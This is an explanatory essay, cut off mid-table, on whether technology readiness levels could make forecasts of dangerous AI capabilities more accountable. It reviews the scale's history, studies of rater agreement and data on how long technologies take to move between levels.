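# Can Technology Readiness Levels Make Forecasts of Dangerous AI Capabilities More Accountable?

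## What readiness levels are and what makes a forecast accountable

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate a technology's maturity on a scale from 1 to 9, from a basic principle at level 1 to a system that has worked in real use at level 9. NASA devised the scale to judge how close a new technology was to being fit for a spacecraft. The US Defense Department later adopted it for weapons, and the European Union for research funding. Reviewers assign a technology its level in a readiness assessment, based on evidence from tests and operations.

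Companies, governments and researchers predict that AI models will soon be able to, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Costly decisions about safeguards depend on these predictions, but they often aren't based on anything definite, and it can be hard to tell afterwards whether they came true. A scale of defined stages, such as technology readiness levels, might help. How much it could help depends on what the levels are and how forecasters can be held accountable for their forecasts.

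### The nine levels

The standard definitions come from John Mankins, then at NASA's Advanced Concepts Office. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, a short white paper, described each level and the kind of work that would reach it. In plainer words:

| Level | What someone has shown | Mankins's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle holds | How the strength of a new fibre changes with temperature |
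| 2 | The principle has a possible use, still speculative | Thin-film devices made from a newly found superconductor |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory experiments confirm the critical function | Bringing a new propellant to the temperature and pressure it needs |
| 4 | The basic parts work together in a laboratory, in rough form | Control algorithms running on a test bench with simulated flight data |
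| 5 | The parts work together in a relevant environment | A new solar-cell material in an array blanket, in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype works in a relevant environment | A small working model of a new radiator, flown on the Space Shuttle |
| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale works in space | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a forerunner of later small rovers |
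| 8 | The actual system is complete and has passed its tests | A new control algorithm, loaded onto the Hubble telescope and tested |
| 9 | The actual system has worked on a real mission | A new AI tool at work in mission control |

Level 6 requires a test in a "relevant environment", meaning conditions that reproduce the features of real use that determine whether the technology works. Mankins's radiator was meant to shed heat through droplets of liquid, and whether it worked would depend on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together. Only space has all three at once, so no test on the ground could earn the radiator level 6. A chamber on the ground is enough for plenty of other hardware, so somebody has to decide case by case which features matter.

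Under Mankins's rules, some technologies skip levels 6 and 7, because those demonstrations serve mostly to reassure managers, but everything in actual use passes through levels 8 and 9 by definition. Each level also applies to a particular version of a technology, so a new engine for an existing launch vehicle starts below the old engine's level 9. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* applies the same rule to the space shuttle's fuel cells, which stood at level 9, while an engineer's idea for a major improvement to them would have stood at level 1. AI developers replace their models every few months, so this rule would matter much more for AI than for fuel cells.

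### One solar array, level by level

The Roll-Out Solar Array, or ROSA, is a sheet of solar cells that rolls up for launch. A composite tube runs along each edge and is flattened when the sheet is rolled up. When a latch is released, the tubes spring back to their round shape and unroll the sheet without a motor. Deployable Space Systems, a small Californian company, developed ROSA. The Air Force Research Laboratory began funding the work in 2008 and NASA in 2009, according to Aerospace America's *Space station experiment may reveal future for satellite solar arrays*.

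Level 1 would be the fact that a flattened tube of this material stores enough energy to spring back, and level 2 would be the idea of using this effect to replace the hinges on rigid panels. NASA's *Affordable Maximum Performance Solar Array System with IMM PV*, a project record, lists a lighter version of the array as moving from level 3 to level 4 between February and August 2012. The basic array may well have been at a higher level by then. Level 5 would have meant something very close to Mankins's own example, a blanket of solar cells in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight.

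In 2014 the company had a working prototype and a demonstration on the ground. ROSA delivered more power per wing in that demonstration than the best arrays of the time, according to NASA's *Impact Story*. *Commercialization of Deployable Space Systems' roll-out solar array (ROSA) technology* (Hoang, White and colleagues, 2016) put ROSA at readiness level 6.

The solar wing was then tested in space. In June 2017 Matt LaPointe, an engineer in Houston, typed a command that unrolled a wing about 1.7 metres wide at the end of the International Space Station's robotic arm. Over six days the team released and retracted it four times and measured its stiffness, its strength and the output of its cells in sun and shadow. In *On-Orbit Results of ISS ROSA (iROSA) and Double Asteroid Redirect Test (DART)* (2023), LaPointe rated that flight "TRL 7/8". His clearest example of level 8 is an array for a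 commercial satellite, which by 2023 had passed all its tests and gone to the customer but had not yet flown. He gave level 9 to the wings that astronauts began installing on the station in June 2021, each about ten times as powerful as the 2017 test article, and to the pair that powered DART, the spacecraft that NASA flew into an asteroid in 2022.

LaPointe was rating his own employer's product, and no readiness scale has a level "7/8". Assessors also disagree about ratings, sometimes badly. But an outsider can check most of the product's progress through the levels, because each level corresponds to an event that either happened or didn't, such as a wing unrolling in orbit in June 2017.

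### From spacecraft to weapons to research grants

Stan Sadin, a researcher at NASA, sketched the first version of the readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen (1989) formally defined in *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems*. Level 7, then the highest, was a system that had proved adequate in space. Héder (2017) traces the scale's later history in *From NASA to EU* and points out that the 1989 paper doesn't use the term "technology readiness level".

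Sadin and his colleagues were trying to solve a handover problem at NASA, where research projects kept producing new technology that missions then failed to use. Managers compared the successes with the failures and found that the successful projects had carried their technology almost to flight readiness. The 1989 scheme therefore set a required level for each kind of component. Electronics could fly after tests in a simulated environment, at level 5, while a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably 7. Héder thinks later users lost this part of the scheme. It seems the most useful part for anyone worried about risk, because it makes the required level depend on what goes wrong if the technology fails.

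NASA was using nine levels by 1991, four years before Mankins's white paper described them in detail. NASA still includes the scale in its engineering rules, in an appendix to *NPR 7123.1D*.

The Pentagon got the scale from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and wanted to know why weapon programmes ran late and over budget. For *Best Practices* (1999), GAO staff asked the managers of 23 technologies what level each had reached when it entered product development. Nineteen of the technologies came from five weapon programmes and the rest from Ford and Hughes. The levels ranged from 2 to 9. Programmes whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 at launch were meeting their cost and schedule targets, while those that had accepted technologies at level 5 or below were having problems. In one of the latter, a programme for an anti-tank munition with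 key technologies at levels 2 and 3, costs grew by 88% and the schedule slipped by 62%.

This evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, because the managers rated their own technologies in hindsight, when many of them knew how the programme had gone, and GAO had picked the five programmes partly because some had run into problems and some hadn't. But the pattern was strong enough for GAO to recommend that the Defense Department use such a scale everywhere and commit to building a weapon only when the key technologies had reached about level 7. The department largely agreed. GAO later recorded that, under the department's revised policy of May 2003, programmes were to use technology demonstrated in a relevant environment or, preferably, an operational one.

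Europe adopted the levels last, starting with the European Space Agency in the mid-2000s. An expert group proposed them for EU research policy in 2011, and from 2014 they applied across Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme, to nanotechnology and software as well as rockets. The definitions had to become broader to cover these fields. Mankins's level 7 is a prototype in space, while in the European Commission's *Horizon 2020* (2017) it is a prototype in an "operational environment", which depends on the technology. Héder objects that nobody had established whether the scale works outside space and weapons, and that without a guide for each discipline applicants would be confused by it or abuse it. The Commission has kept the scale, and its staff used it in *Scaling up ideas* (2025) to analyse projects under the successor programme. Héder's objection also matters for AI, since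 using the scale there would again extend it to a new field.

### Four terms from AI safety

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could enable or cause severe harm, such as finding unknown flaws in a hospital's software and using them to break in.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Evaluators might build a copy of a company's network, have the model attack it, and count the machines it takes over.

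A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer must put stronger safeguards in place. For example, a company might set one at the point where a model can give a biology graduate substantial help in making a pathogen. Actual thresholds differ between companies and change between editions of a company's policy.

The developer sets out those thresholds, and the safeguards for each, in a published policy called a safety framework. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023.

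Forecasts matter because safeguards take time to build. A company that starts improving its security on the day its model crosses a threshold has started too late, so it needs a rough idea beforehand of when that will happen.

### What makes a forecast accountable

A forecast is accountable if it meets four conditions:

1. The claim is precise enough for people to find it false.
2. It carries a date and a probability.
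3. Someone other than the forecaster decides whether the event happened.
4. The result earns a score, or has some other consequence.

Forecasters can escape accountability if a forecast lacks a date, a probability, an independent judge or a score. Without a date, they can always say the event is still to come. Without a probability, nobody can tell a hunch from a near-certainty. Forecasters who judge their own predictions can decide they were more or less right, and without a score, being wrong has no consequences.

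The forecast "AI will soon make bioterrorism much easier" meets none of the four criteria. Whoever made it could still defend it in ten years, whatever had happened, because "soon", "much" and "easier" can mean almost anything.

This version, with invented numbers, passes: "There is a 30% probability that by 31 December 2028 a randomised trial with at least 100 novices will find that those with an AI model complete a named laboratory procedure, a harmless stand-in for a step in making a pathogen, at least twice as often as those with only a web search. Three biologists, named today and employed by no AI company, will decide whether a trial qualifies." The trial measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the other means they have. The forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens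 and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The forecaster scores 0.09 if no such trial appears and 0.49 if one does, and publishes the score beside all the others.

A forecast like this can still be badly wrong, and accountability only makes it possible to find out. It can also be right about something that doesn't matter much, because novices in a trial differ from terrorists. A single outcome is very little evidence of whether a probability of 30% was accurate. Checking that takes many forecasts, to see whether events the forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

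### A level is not a forecast

Most real forecasts fall somewhere between those two, including one about ROSA. In 2017 Aerospace America described a plan for the array to reach space in operational form "in two or three years". This forecast is fairly precise and has a rough date, but it gives no probability, and the article named nobody to judge whether it came true. That period ended in 2020, and the first working wings went up to the station in June 2021.

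The delay did not change ROSA's rating, which rested on what the 2017 flight had shown. A TRL records what someone has demonstrated, while a forecast is a claim about when someone will demonstrate something more. GAO's definitions refer only to past demonstrations. In 1999 GAO described levels of "demonstrated performance", and more recently its *Appendix VIII* described levels "based on demonstrations of capabilities".

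GAO also valued the scale for its power to "presage" cost overruns and delays, a prediction it based on comparing programmes that had started at different levels. But a rating of 6 doesn't indicate when a technology will reach 7. To estimate that, a forecaster needs to know how long other technologies took to make the same step, and whether AI moves at a similar pace.

With AI, there is also a gap between what evaluators have shown a model can do and what it can actually do. Test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, so a half-hearted test leads to too low a readiness level. That kind of mistake wastes some time and money when the technology is a solar array, but it delays safeguards when the technology is a dangerous AI capability.

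A staged forecast gives a probability of reaching each of several ordered stages by a date. The forecaster has to supply the dates and probabilities, because a readiness scale can't. A scale can't supply an independent judge either, and the practice so far isn't encouraging, since GAO's raters in 1999 were the technologies' own managers. It might well help with consequences, since the Pentagon's rule already ties a decision worth billions to a demonstration. It would probably help most with the first condition, precision, because each level describes something people can observe, but two assessors with the same evidence might still assign different levels.

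## How a level is assigned and how far it can be trusted

A readiness level is a judgement about test records that reviewers reach by following a procedure. The audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), details one in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), written with help from more than 180 experts. The guide divides an assessment into five steps: plan it and choose a team, identify the critical technologies, assess them, write a report, and use the findings. To assess a technology, the team compares its test records with exit criteria, which state the evidence needed to complete each level.

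### From test records to a number

Suppose a company wants to sell a roll-out solar wing 20 metres long, for satellites that will work for fifteen years. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

The team first picks the critical technologies. GAO counts a technology as critical if it is new, or used in a new way, and the system can't meet its requirements on time and on budget without it. The wing's solar cells are a standard product, so the team leaves them out. The long, springy tubes that unroll the wing are new, so they go on the list. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015) conducted interviews in seven organisations for *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* and found that teams do this step in very different ways. Some oil companies rate every nut and bolt in an enormous spreadsheet. Raytheon, a defence company, saves a lot of work by rating only the critical technologies, but it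 has to revisit its list whenever the design changes, and a risky part left off the list never gets a rating.

Next the team defines the intended use and the relevant environment. The tubes will have to unroll in a vacuum, in the cold and without weight. Radiation will wear down the cells over the years but hardly affects the unrolling, so the team leaves it out. The exit criteria in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* require this definition in writing to complete level 4. A team that defined the environment after its tests could pick a definition that the tests happened to satisfy.

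The team then gathers its evidence. Level 1 requires a peer-reviewed publication, level 2 a written description of the use and its benefits, and level 9 the results of a real mission. Levels 4 to 8 mainly require a documented test whose results agree with the engineers' predictions. If a wing unrolled perfectly in a test but for reasons nobody had predicted, the test wouldn't strictly qualify.

The middle levels are where most of the arguments happen. In NASA's criteria for hardware they look like this:

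| Level | What the team builds | Where it works | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A rough, low-fidelity assembly | Laboratory | Agreement with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | A medium-fidelity assembly | Simulated operational environment | Agreement with predictions, and a definition of the scaling requirements |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype that "adequately addresses all critical scaling issues" | Relevant environment | Agreement with predictions |
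| 7 | A high-fidelity engineering unit that does the same | Actual operational environment | Agreement with predictions |

Finally, the team agrees on a level and records it in a report with the evidence. GAO distinguishes formal assessments, made for the officials who decide whether a programme goes ahead, from the more frequent ones that developers carry out for their own use. It wants the formal ones to be credible, objective, reliable and useful. The rating applies to one date and doesn't measure risk, which GAO leaves to a separate assessment. GAO also recommends a plan for maturing any technology that falls short.

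### Level 5 or level 6?

The company builds a wing 10 metres long, half the final length. Engineers hang it from a rig that carries its weight and unroll it twenty times in a cold vacuum chamber, and it works every time. They also measure how it sways, because a floppy wing can disturb the satellite's aim. The wing sways 0.4 times a second, within 8% of their prediction.

A structures engineer on the review team gives the tubes level 6 because they are built to the flight design, the chamber reproduces vacuum and cold, and the results match the predictions. A colleague who manages satellite missions gives them level 5 because nobody has tested anything as flexible as the full wing. If the tubes and the weight per metre stay the same, the rate of sway falls with the square of the length, so the full wing will sway only 0.1 times a second. The colleague adds that weightlessness might cause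 a problem that doesn't show up on the rig. The engineer replies that the square law is textbook mechanics and the test has confirmed the model, so the team has dealt with scaling.

Both reviewers have read the criteria correctly. NASA's wording for the test records is identical at levels 6 and 7, and level 5 adds only the definition of scaling requirements. The rating therefore depends on whether half a wing is "medium" or "high" fidelity and on what "adequately" means. NASA sets no tolerance for "agreement", so the reviewers also have to decide whether 8% is close enough. A third reviewer could insist on a flight, because NASA's heading for level 6 mentions an operational environment while the description beside it mentions a relevant environment. The National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*, reprinted from a NASA draft, has the same mismatch.

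The answer can matter a great deal because the Pentagon expects a technology to reach level 6 before a weapon enters full development. A forecaster who had given the tubes a 30% chance of reaching level 6 by the review date would also score much better if the manager prevailed than if the engineer did, even though the wing would be no different. The same dispute would arise over an AI model that had broken into a mock-up of a company's network, since someone would have to decide whether the mock-up was close enough to a real network.

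### What users of the scale complain about

Olechowski and her colleagues studied how often such problems come up in practice and what they look like. They spoke to 19 people at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google, read the organisations' guidelines, and sorted the complaints into 15 groups. Two of the groups, complaints that assessors are subjective and that the scale is imprecise, concern whether a rating is right.

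Complaints about subjectivity are mostly about optimism. An engineering manager at John Deere said that "the person who favors the technology will interpret the TRL higher" than everyone else. That person is often the assessor, because the lead engineer knows a complex technology best. Besides optimism, Olechowski and colleagues list competition for money, a wish to avoid scrutiny, and awareness of what the engineer has already invested in the project.

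The level definitions are imprecise. A risk manager at Bombardier described reviews in which everyone had read the definition but understood it differently, so one person asked for a specific test while another thought a simulation would be enough. Alstom's divisions were using at least three versions of the scale. The usual definitions also don't cover the common case in which a technology passes some of its tests and fails others.

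These interviews show that the problems exist but not how common they are, because the researchers were looking for problems and spoke to very few people. Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) tried to rank the complaints in a follow-up study, *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*. They invited about 5,370 members of a society of systems engineers, along with online discussion groups, and got 167 usable replies. For the ranking, 113 people each saw 15 sets of five complaints and picked the most and least critical in each. A complaint could score from +5, if everyone always picked it as the most critical, to −5.

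Imprecision scored 0.35 and subjectivity 0.15, ranking around sixth and ninth of the 15 complaints. Tomaschek and colleagues point out that the order of the middle ranks isn't very reliable, because the scores are close together and respondents disagreed widely. They picked subjectivity as the most critical complaint 123 times and as the least critical 106 times. Respondents may have disagreed because some work where reviews are strict and others work where they aren't.

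The users' biggest worry, at 1.83, was that the scale rates parts separately, while systems often fail where the parts meet. Many organisations give a whole system the level of its least mature part, which a BP manager said can mislead. In the manager's example, an entire blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, was at level 3 because nobody had tested its new valves under the sea. A fairly easy test in a pressure chamber would have taken the valves to level 5.

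What to do when a proven system changes or moves to a new environment ranked third on the list, at 1.30. Under NASA's rule, a new version of a system loses the old one's level 9, and a proven unit also loses level 9 in a new environment. But people at NASA told the interviewers they were still debating whether one new component lowers the level of a whole vehicle.

### Whether assessors agree

To find out how far apart two assessors would be on the same technology, researchers have to give several people the same evidence and compare their ratings, because a survey of opinions can't show this.

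Malcolm Townes did this on a small scale in a 2025 pilot study. In *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, Townes rewrote NASA's scale for university offices that license inventions, with ten levels from 0 to 9, worked examples and more explicit definitions. Townes then prepared one- or two-page summaries of ten technologies and invited 22 people experienced in judging technologies to rate them. Five took part, and four of them rated all ten technologies twice, at least two weeks apart.

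The five raters disagreed widely. They gave one technology levels 2, 3, 5, 5 and 9. Among the four who rated everything, the gap between the highest and lowest rating averaged five levels in the first round and 3.6 in the second. Raters repeated their own earlier rating in only 14 of 40 cases.

Townes summarised the agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the technologies. It is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if a rating carries no information about the technology. Between raters, it was about 0 in the first round and 0.21 in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. Between each rater's first and second attempts, it was 0.56.

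The test was harsh because the raters had little training, couldn't discuss the cases, and worked from summaries written like marketing sheets instead of from test records. Five raters are also too few for a firm estimate. Townes presents the study as a trial of methods and suspects that better instruction would help. But people do rate technologies from summaries like these, which are often the best information investors and journalists have.

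A more encouraging figure comes from health research. *Adaptation of the technology readiness levels for impact assessment in implementation sciences* (Salvador-Carulla, Woods and colleagues, 2024) presents a checklist version of the scale for projects such as new mental health services. Ten researchers, six of them new to the field, used it to rate six real projects. The intraclass correlation between their ratings was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.98).

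However, that 0.90 is the reliability of the average of all ten ratings, and averaging removes a lot of individual error. If R is the reliability of the average of k raters, the reliability of one rater is R / (k − (k − 1)R). With R = 0.90 and k = 10, that is 0.90 / 1.90, or about 0.47, with an interval from about 0.22 to 0.83. Salvador-Carulla and colleagues class anything below 0.5 as poor. They had also improved the checklist and the case summaries after a first round of ratings, so reliability may be lower on a new set of cases.

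By the same arithmetic, a panel's average rating is more reliable than a single rater's. If single raters agree only as well as they did in Townes's second round, at 0.21, the average of ten ratings would still have a reliability of about 0.73. This works only if the panelists rate separately, because a committee that talks until it agrees may end up with the view of its most confident member.

In neither study did trained assessors apply NASA's own scale to real test records. Townes found no indication that anyone had ever established that scale's reliability, even though it has guided spending on weapons and spacecraft for decades.

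But the ratings can't be pure noise. Olechowski and her colleagues cite a GAO study of 62 weapon programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of development finished more or less on time and on budget. The others' development costs grew by 32% on average, and their schedules slipped by 20 months. Programmes with immature technologies may well have been more ambitious in other ways too, so the immaturity may not have caused the overruns. Errors in individual ratings also partly cancel out over 62 programmes, but not when a forecast, or a decision about safeguards, depends on the level of a single technology.

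### What the scale lost outside NASA

Héder argues that the scale became less precise as it spread. Later users dropped the 1989 rule that let electronics fly at a lower level than propulsion systems. Under that rule, reviewers knew what decision depended on a borderline rating. A dispute over level 5 or 6 wouldn't have mattered much for a circuit board, which could fly at either level, but it would have decided whether an engine could fly.

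Users also dropped NASA's overlapping ranges. NASA's general research covered levels 1 to 4 and its more focused projects covered levels 3 to 7, so a technology at level 3 or 4 could belong in either, and a rating that was off by one did little harm. Many EU funding calls instead set the levels at which projects should start and finish, which gives an applicant near the boundary a good reason to argue for whichever level fits the call.

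NASA, the Pentagon and large companies developed assessment guides along with the scale and began using assessors from outside the development team. An international standard for space systems, published in 2013, gives three examples of each level and lists the documented achievements that level requires. But when the EU extended the scale to most of its research programme, only space, weapons and to some extent software had guides of this kind. Héder argues that nobody can establish a level beyond dispute without defined criteria.

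Some of the precision was possible only in space, where the environment stays the same from one decade to the next, whereas in computing it changes. Héder's example is SHA-1, a method from the 1990s for detecting whether someone has altered a file. It was clearly at level 9, in use all over the world. By 2015 the computing power to forge a match cost around $100,000, and SHA-1 was obsolete because attackers' computers had improved, though the method itself hadn't changed. The scale has no level for a technology that used to work. Héder concludes that a rating in computing is meaningful only with a named environment and a date.

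That seems right for AI too, and most of all for cyberattack. A model that can break into a typical company's network one year may fail the next, after companies have fixed the flaws it relied on. It may also succeed against far better defences once someone gives it better tools.

Héder worked only from public documents, which give good support for the history of what users dropped. The warning that applicants would abuse the scale was a prediction, because hardly any of the EU projects bound by the scale had finished when Héder wrote.

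### Levels that followed the calendar

Ratings have gone wrong in the US nuclear weapons programme, even though the organisation responsible has plenty of experience and strict rules. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, rates the major components of each warhead it modernises. It uses both technology readiness levels and manufacturing readiness levels, a related scale for how ready a factory is to produce a component.

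For *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (2022), Metcalf, Schendt and Vera collected about 50,000 records on some 400 components, hoping to predict when new warheads would be ready. The manufacturing levels were useless for this, because components with high ratings kept running into production problems. The analysts asked the production sites why, and learned that the sites had often raised the levels when a programme reached a milestone, "whether or not a component was producible".

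The paper gives this finding one paragraph, bases it on conversations, and doesn't count how many sites did this or how often. But the finding explains the pattern in the data, and the motive is easy to see. If a plan requires a certain level by a certain date, reporting a lower one means admitting a delay. AI developers could be tempted to do the opposite and rate a dangerous capability too low if a higher rating obliged them to pay for safeguards.

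The technology readiness levels in the same programmes were more reliable, and the analysts based their schedule estimates on them. They think this is because the levels are enforced more strictly. Other milestones can go ahead "with risk", before the work is complete, but a warhead can't reach its first production unit until every component is at level 8. Contractors had still applied the levels inconsistently, and some components appeared to reach levels in the wrong order, mostly because of late paperwork. A few did drop to a lower level, because a technology didn't work as expected or an old one didn't meet the new requirements. The analysts kept those reversals in their data as a sign of how often an earlier rating had been wrong.

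### Remedies

The most obvious way to make the levels more precise is to write exit criteria for the particular product before testing begins. For the solar wing, the team could have agreed that level 6 requires a wing at least 15 metres long, tested in vacuum and cold, with its sway within 10% of the prediction. A 10-metre wing would then not have met the criteria, and the engineer and the manager would have had no reason to disagree. A systems engineering manager at John Deere wanted criteria for each type of product for this reason, but the company had no standard way of producing them.

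It is uncertain how much raters' agreement improves with better wording. Two directors of university licensing offices found most of Townes's new definitions clear, but the raters still disagreed widely, so definitions that look clear aren't enough to produce agreement. The health researchers' checklist did better after a round of revision. Neither study measured the improvement directly by having the same people rate the same cases with both the old and the new wording.

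Townes also suggests merging the ten levels into five. Raters would probably agree more often, partly because they would have fewer levels to choose from. But the gaps between ratings in the pilot averaged several levels, so many of the disagreements would have remained, and a five-level scale would give less detail about how far a technology had developed.

Rating calculators are meant to make assessors more consistent. Assessors answer a fixed series of questions and the calculator works out the level from their answers, so nobody can skip a requirement or start from the number they want. Assessors still have to use judgement in each answer, such as when deciding whether a prototype has dealt with its scaling issues. NNSA recently introduced a calculator along with a more rigorous assessment process, and its effect isn't known yet. Newer warhead programmes look less mature than their predecessors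 did at the same milestone, which Metcalf and colleagues say could be because assessors have become stricter or because the new designs are more ambitious.

Independent review addresses the bias of assessors who want the technology to succeed. It would have helped with the manufacturing levels, because an outsider has no milestone to meet. It wouldn't have settled the argument over the wing, where neither reviewer was biased. There is little direct evidence that formal reviews improve results. Olechowski and her colleagues cite one study of US defence programmes that found no significant correlation between carrying out a formal readiness assessment and programme performance. That may be because reviews don't help much, because managers ignore them, or because troubled programmes get more of them.

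Another way to protect ratings is to make low ones easier to admit. At BP, a project whose technology misses the required level can go ahead if 15 people sign a waiver, including engineers, independent verifiers and vice presidents. The Pentagon also allows waivers, based on the project manager's plan for reducing the risk. With a waiver, staff can record the technology as level 5 and name the people who accepted the risk, so nobody has to call it level 6 to keep the project going. The interviewers found no formal waiver procedure at the other companies or at NASA, and they didn't check whether the waivers made BP's ratings more honest.

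## How long technologies take to move between levels

Forecasters can estimate when a technology will reach its next level from how long earlier technologies took to make the same transition. Few people have collected these transition times. The most detailed public set covers only 19 technologies, and one of them, a tiltrotor aircraft, distorts many of the averages.

### A typical step takes about a year

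The data come from Peisen and colleagues, who interviewed NASA staff in the late 1990s about aeronautical technologies, including wings, engine seals, grooved runways and air traffic control software. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, used the data to test what managers can learn about schedules from readiness levels. Twelve of the technologies had reached level 9. The records for the other seven cover only the first five transitions, up to level 6.

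Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It's All Rocket Science*, printed the individual times, which give these figures in years:

| Step | Technologies | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 3 to 4 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 to 5 | 19 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 to 6 | 19 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 6 to 7 | 12 | 1.25 | 2.1 | 8 |
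| 7 to 8 | 12 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 12 |
| 8 to 9 | 12 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 11 |

The median time to move up a level hardly changes from one step to the next. The mean is higher from level 5 onwards because a few technologies stayed at those levels for many years.

The step from level 6 to level 7 shows how much one slow case can raise the mean. The twelve times are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.5, 6 and 8 years, with a mean of 2.06 and a median of 1.25. The longest is for the tiltrotor, the technology behind the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Without it, the mean falls to 1.52 and the median to 1.0. If the tiltrotor had taken 18 years, the mean would have risen to 2.89 and the median would have stayed at 1.25. El-Khoury and Kenley recommend the median for small, lopsided samples like this one.

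They also recommend giving a range around the median. In the simplest method they tried, the 95% confidence interval for the median of 19 values runs from the fifth-smallest value to the fifteenth-smallest. For the step from level 5 to 6, that is 0.5 to 2 years. They prefer the bootstrap, in which a computer draws many random samples from the original values, allowing repeats, and takes the median of each. It gave narrower intervals for nearly every step. Both methods measure uncertainty about the median, so the next technology can easily fall outside the interval. Three of the 19 technologies took longer than two years to go from level 5 to 6, including the tiltrotor, which took 22 years.

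Someone writing a staged forecast also can't estimate the total time by adding up the median time for each step. The eight medians in the table add up to 8.6 years, but the twelve technologies that went from level 1 to level 9 took a median of more than 14 years. The fastest, a tool for managing traffic on the ground at airports, took 3.4 years, and the tiltrotor took 47. Most of these technologies got through most levels quickly but spent years on one or two, which differed between technologies.

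The times are rough because they rest on people's memories, and Peisen's team smoothed some of them when the staff couldn't remember. Some are accurate only to the nearest year, which probably explains why so many are exactly one year. A graphite-fibre bushing is recorded as taking 1.9 years for each of its eight steps, presumably because somebody remembered a total of about 15 years and divided it by eight.

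### Whether a fast start predicts a fast finish

El-Khoury and Kenley found that the time a technology still needed to reach level 9 was easier to predict at level 6 than at earlier levels. The standard deviation of that time was more than 10 years for technologies at any level up to 5, and 5.6 years for those at level 6. El-Khoury and Kenley take the drop as support for GAO's view that risk becomes low at about level 7.

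However, the tiltrotor causes nearly all of the drop, because it spent 22 years between levels 5 and 6. Without it, the standard deviation is 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6. The standard deviation still shrinks as technologies mature, but gradually, from 6.4 years at level 1 to 3.7 at level 7, and some shrinkage is inevitable because fewer steps remain. GAO's threshold may still be right, since GAO had other evidence for it, but these 19 technologies add little support.

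El-Khoury and Kenley also found that technologies that started fast mostly kept going fast up to level 5. The times taken to move from level 2 to 3 and from level 3 to 4 had a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale), where 1 would be a perfect match, and five of the six correlations among the first four steps were above 0.6. The pattern disappeared after level 6, with correlations between the step from 6 to 7 and the first four steps ranging from −0.07 to 0.34. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because a research laboratory often passes a technology to a team building an operational system after level 6.

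I would be natural to trust the early correlations more than the late ones, which rest on 12 technologies at most.

Smoothing could have inflated the correlations between early steps, because anyone who divides a remembered total evenly across several levels gives those levels equal durations. The correlations involving late steps include one of −0.61 between the first step and the last. It would mean that technologies that start slowly tend to finish quickly, but it is probably due to chance.

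El-Khoury and Kenley then compared a dozen forecasting methods. The simplest applied the same median time for a step to every technology, while the more elaborate ones used the time each technology had taken on its earlier steps. The best method, which predicted each step by regression on the earlier ones, cut the median forecast error by 15%. They warn that this improvement may be due to overfitting or chance, and they suggest using plain medians until someone tests the method on more data.

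One of the printed forecasts matches the times of an electrical de-icing system. The step from level 6 to 7 took 6 years. With only the first step known, the forecast for it was about 1.2 years. With four steps known, the forecast rose to 4.3 years, which was closer. But all four steps had taken a year or less, so it is hard to see why they would lead to a forecast of a long delay.

### Larger sets of times

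El-Khoury and Kenley also had transition times for 582 technologies that the US Army commissioned between 2005 and 2009. The times came from planned dates, which they read off briefing charts with errors of up to half a year. Most of the technologies had times for only one or two steps, typically between levels 3 and 6. Planned dates leave out delays, which forecasters most need to know about.

El-Khoury added random variation to the plans, in line with past delays on Pentagon projects, and tested whether each level takes a measurable amount of time. All eight comparisons were highly significant. El-Khoury and Kenley conclude that dropping a level from the scale would lose information about schedules. The test was easy to pass, though, because it compared single steps with longer stretches that contained them, and two steps nearly always take longer than one.

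Crépin and colleagues looked for a similar pace in 27 assessments from an Energy Department programme for stabilising nuclear materials. The department had rated its technologies on a different maturity scale, so the researchers tried 33 ways of converting its scores to readiness levels and chose one. The resulting times didn't differ significantly from NASA's, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, they could easily have missed a real difference.

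The nuclear weapons data that Metcalf and colleagues collected are better, because they record when some 400 real components reached their levels. The analysts calculated the mean and standard deviation of the time each step took. To estimate how long a component would take to get from its current level to level 8, they added the means for the steps in between. They calculated the standard deviation of that total by taking the square root of the sum of the steps' squared standard deviations.

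They stopped at level 8 because NNSA assigns level 9 to every component exactly one year after the first finished weapon. The time from level 8 to level 9 therefore doesn't indicate how hard the component was to develop.

Here is the calculation for a component at level 4, with invented numbers:

| Step | Mean (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 to 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
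| 6 to 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 to 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
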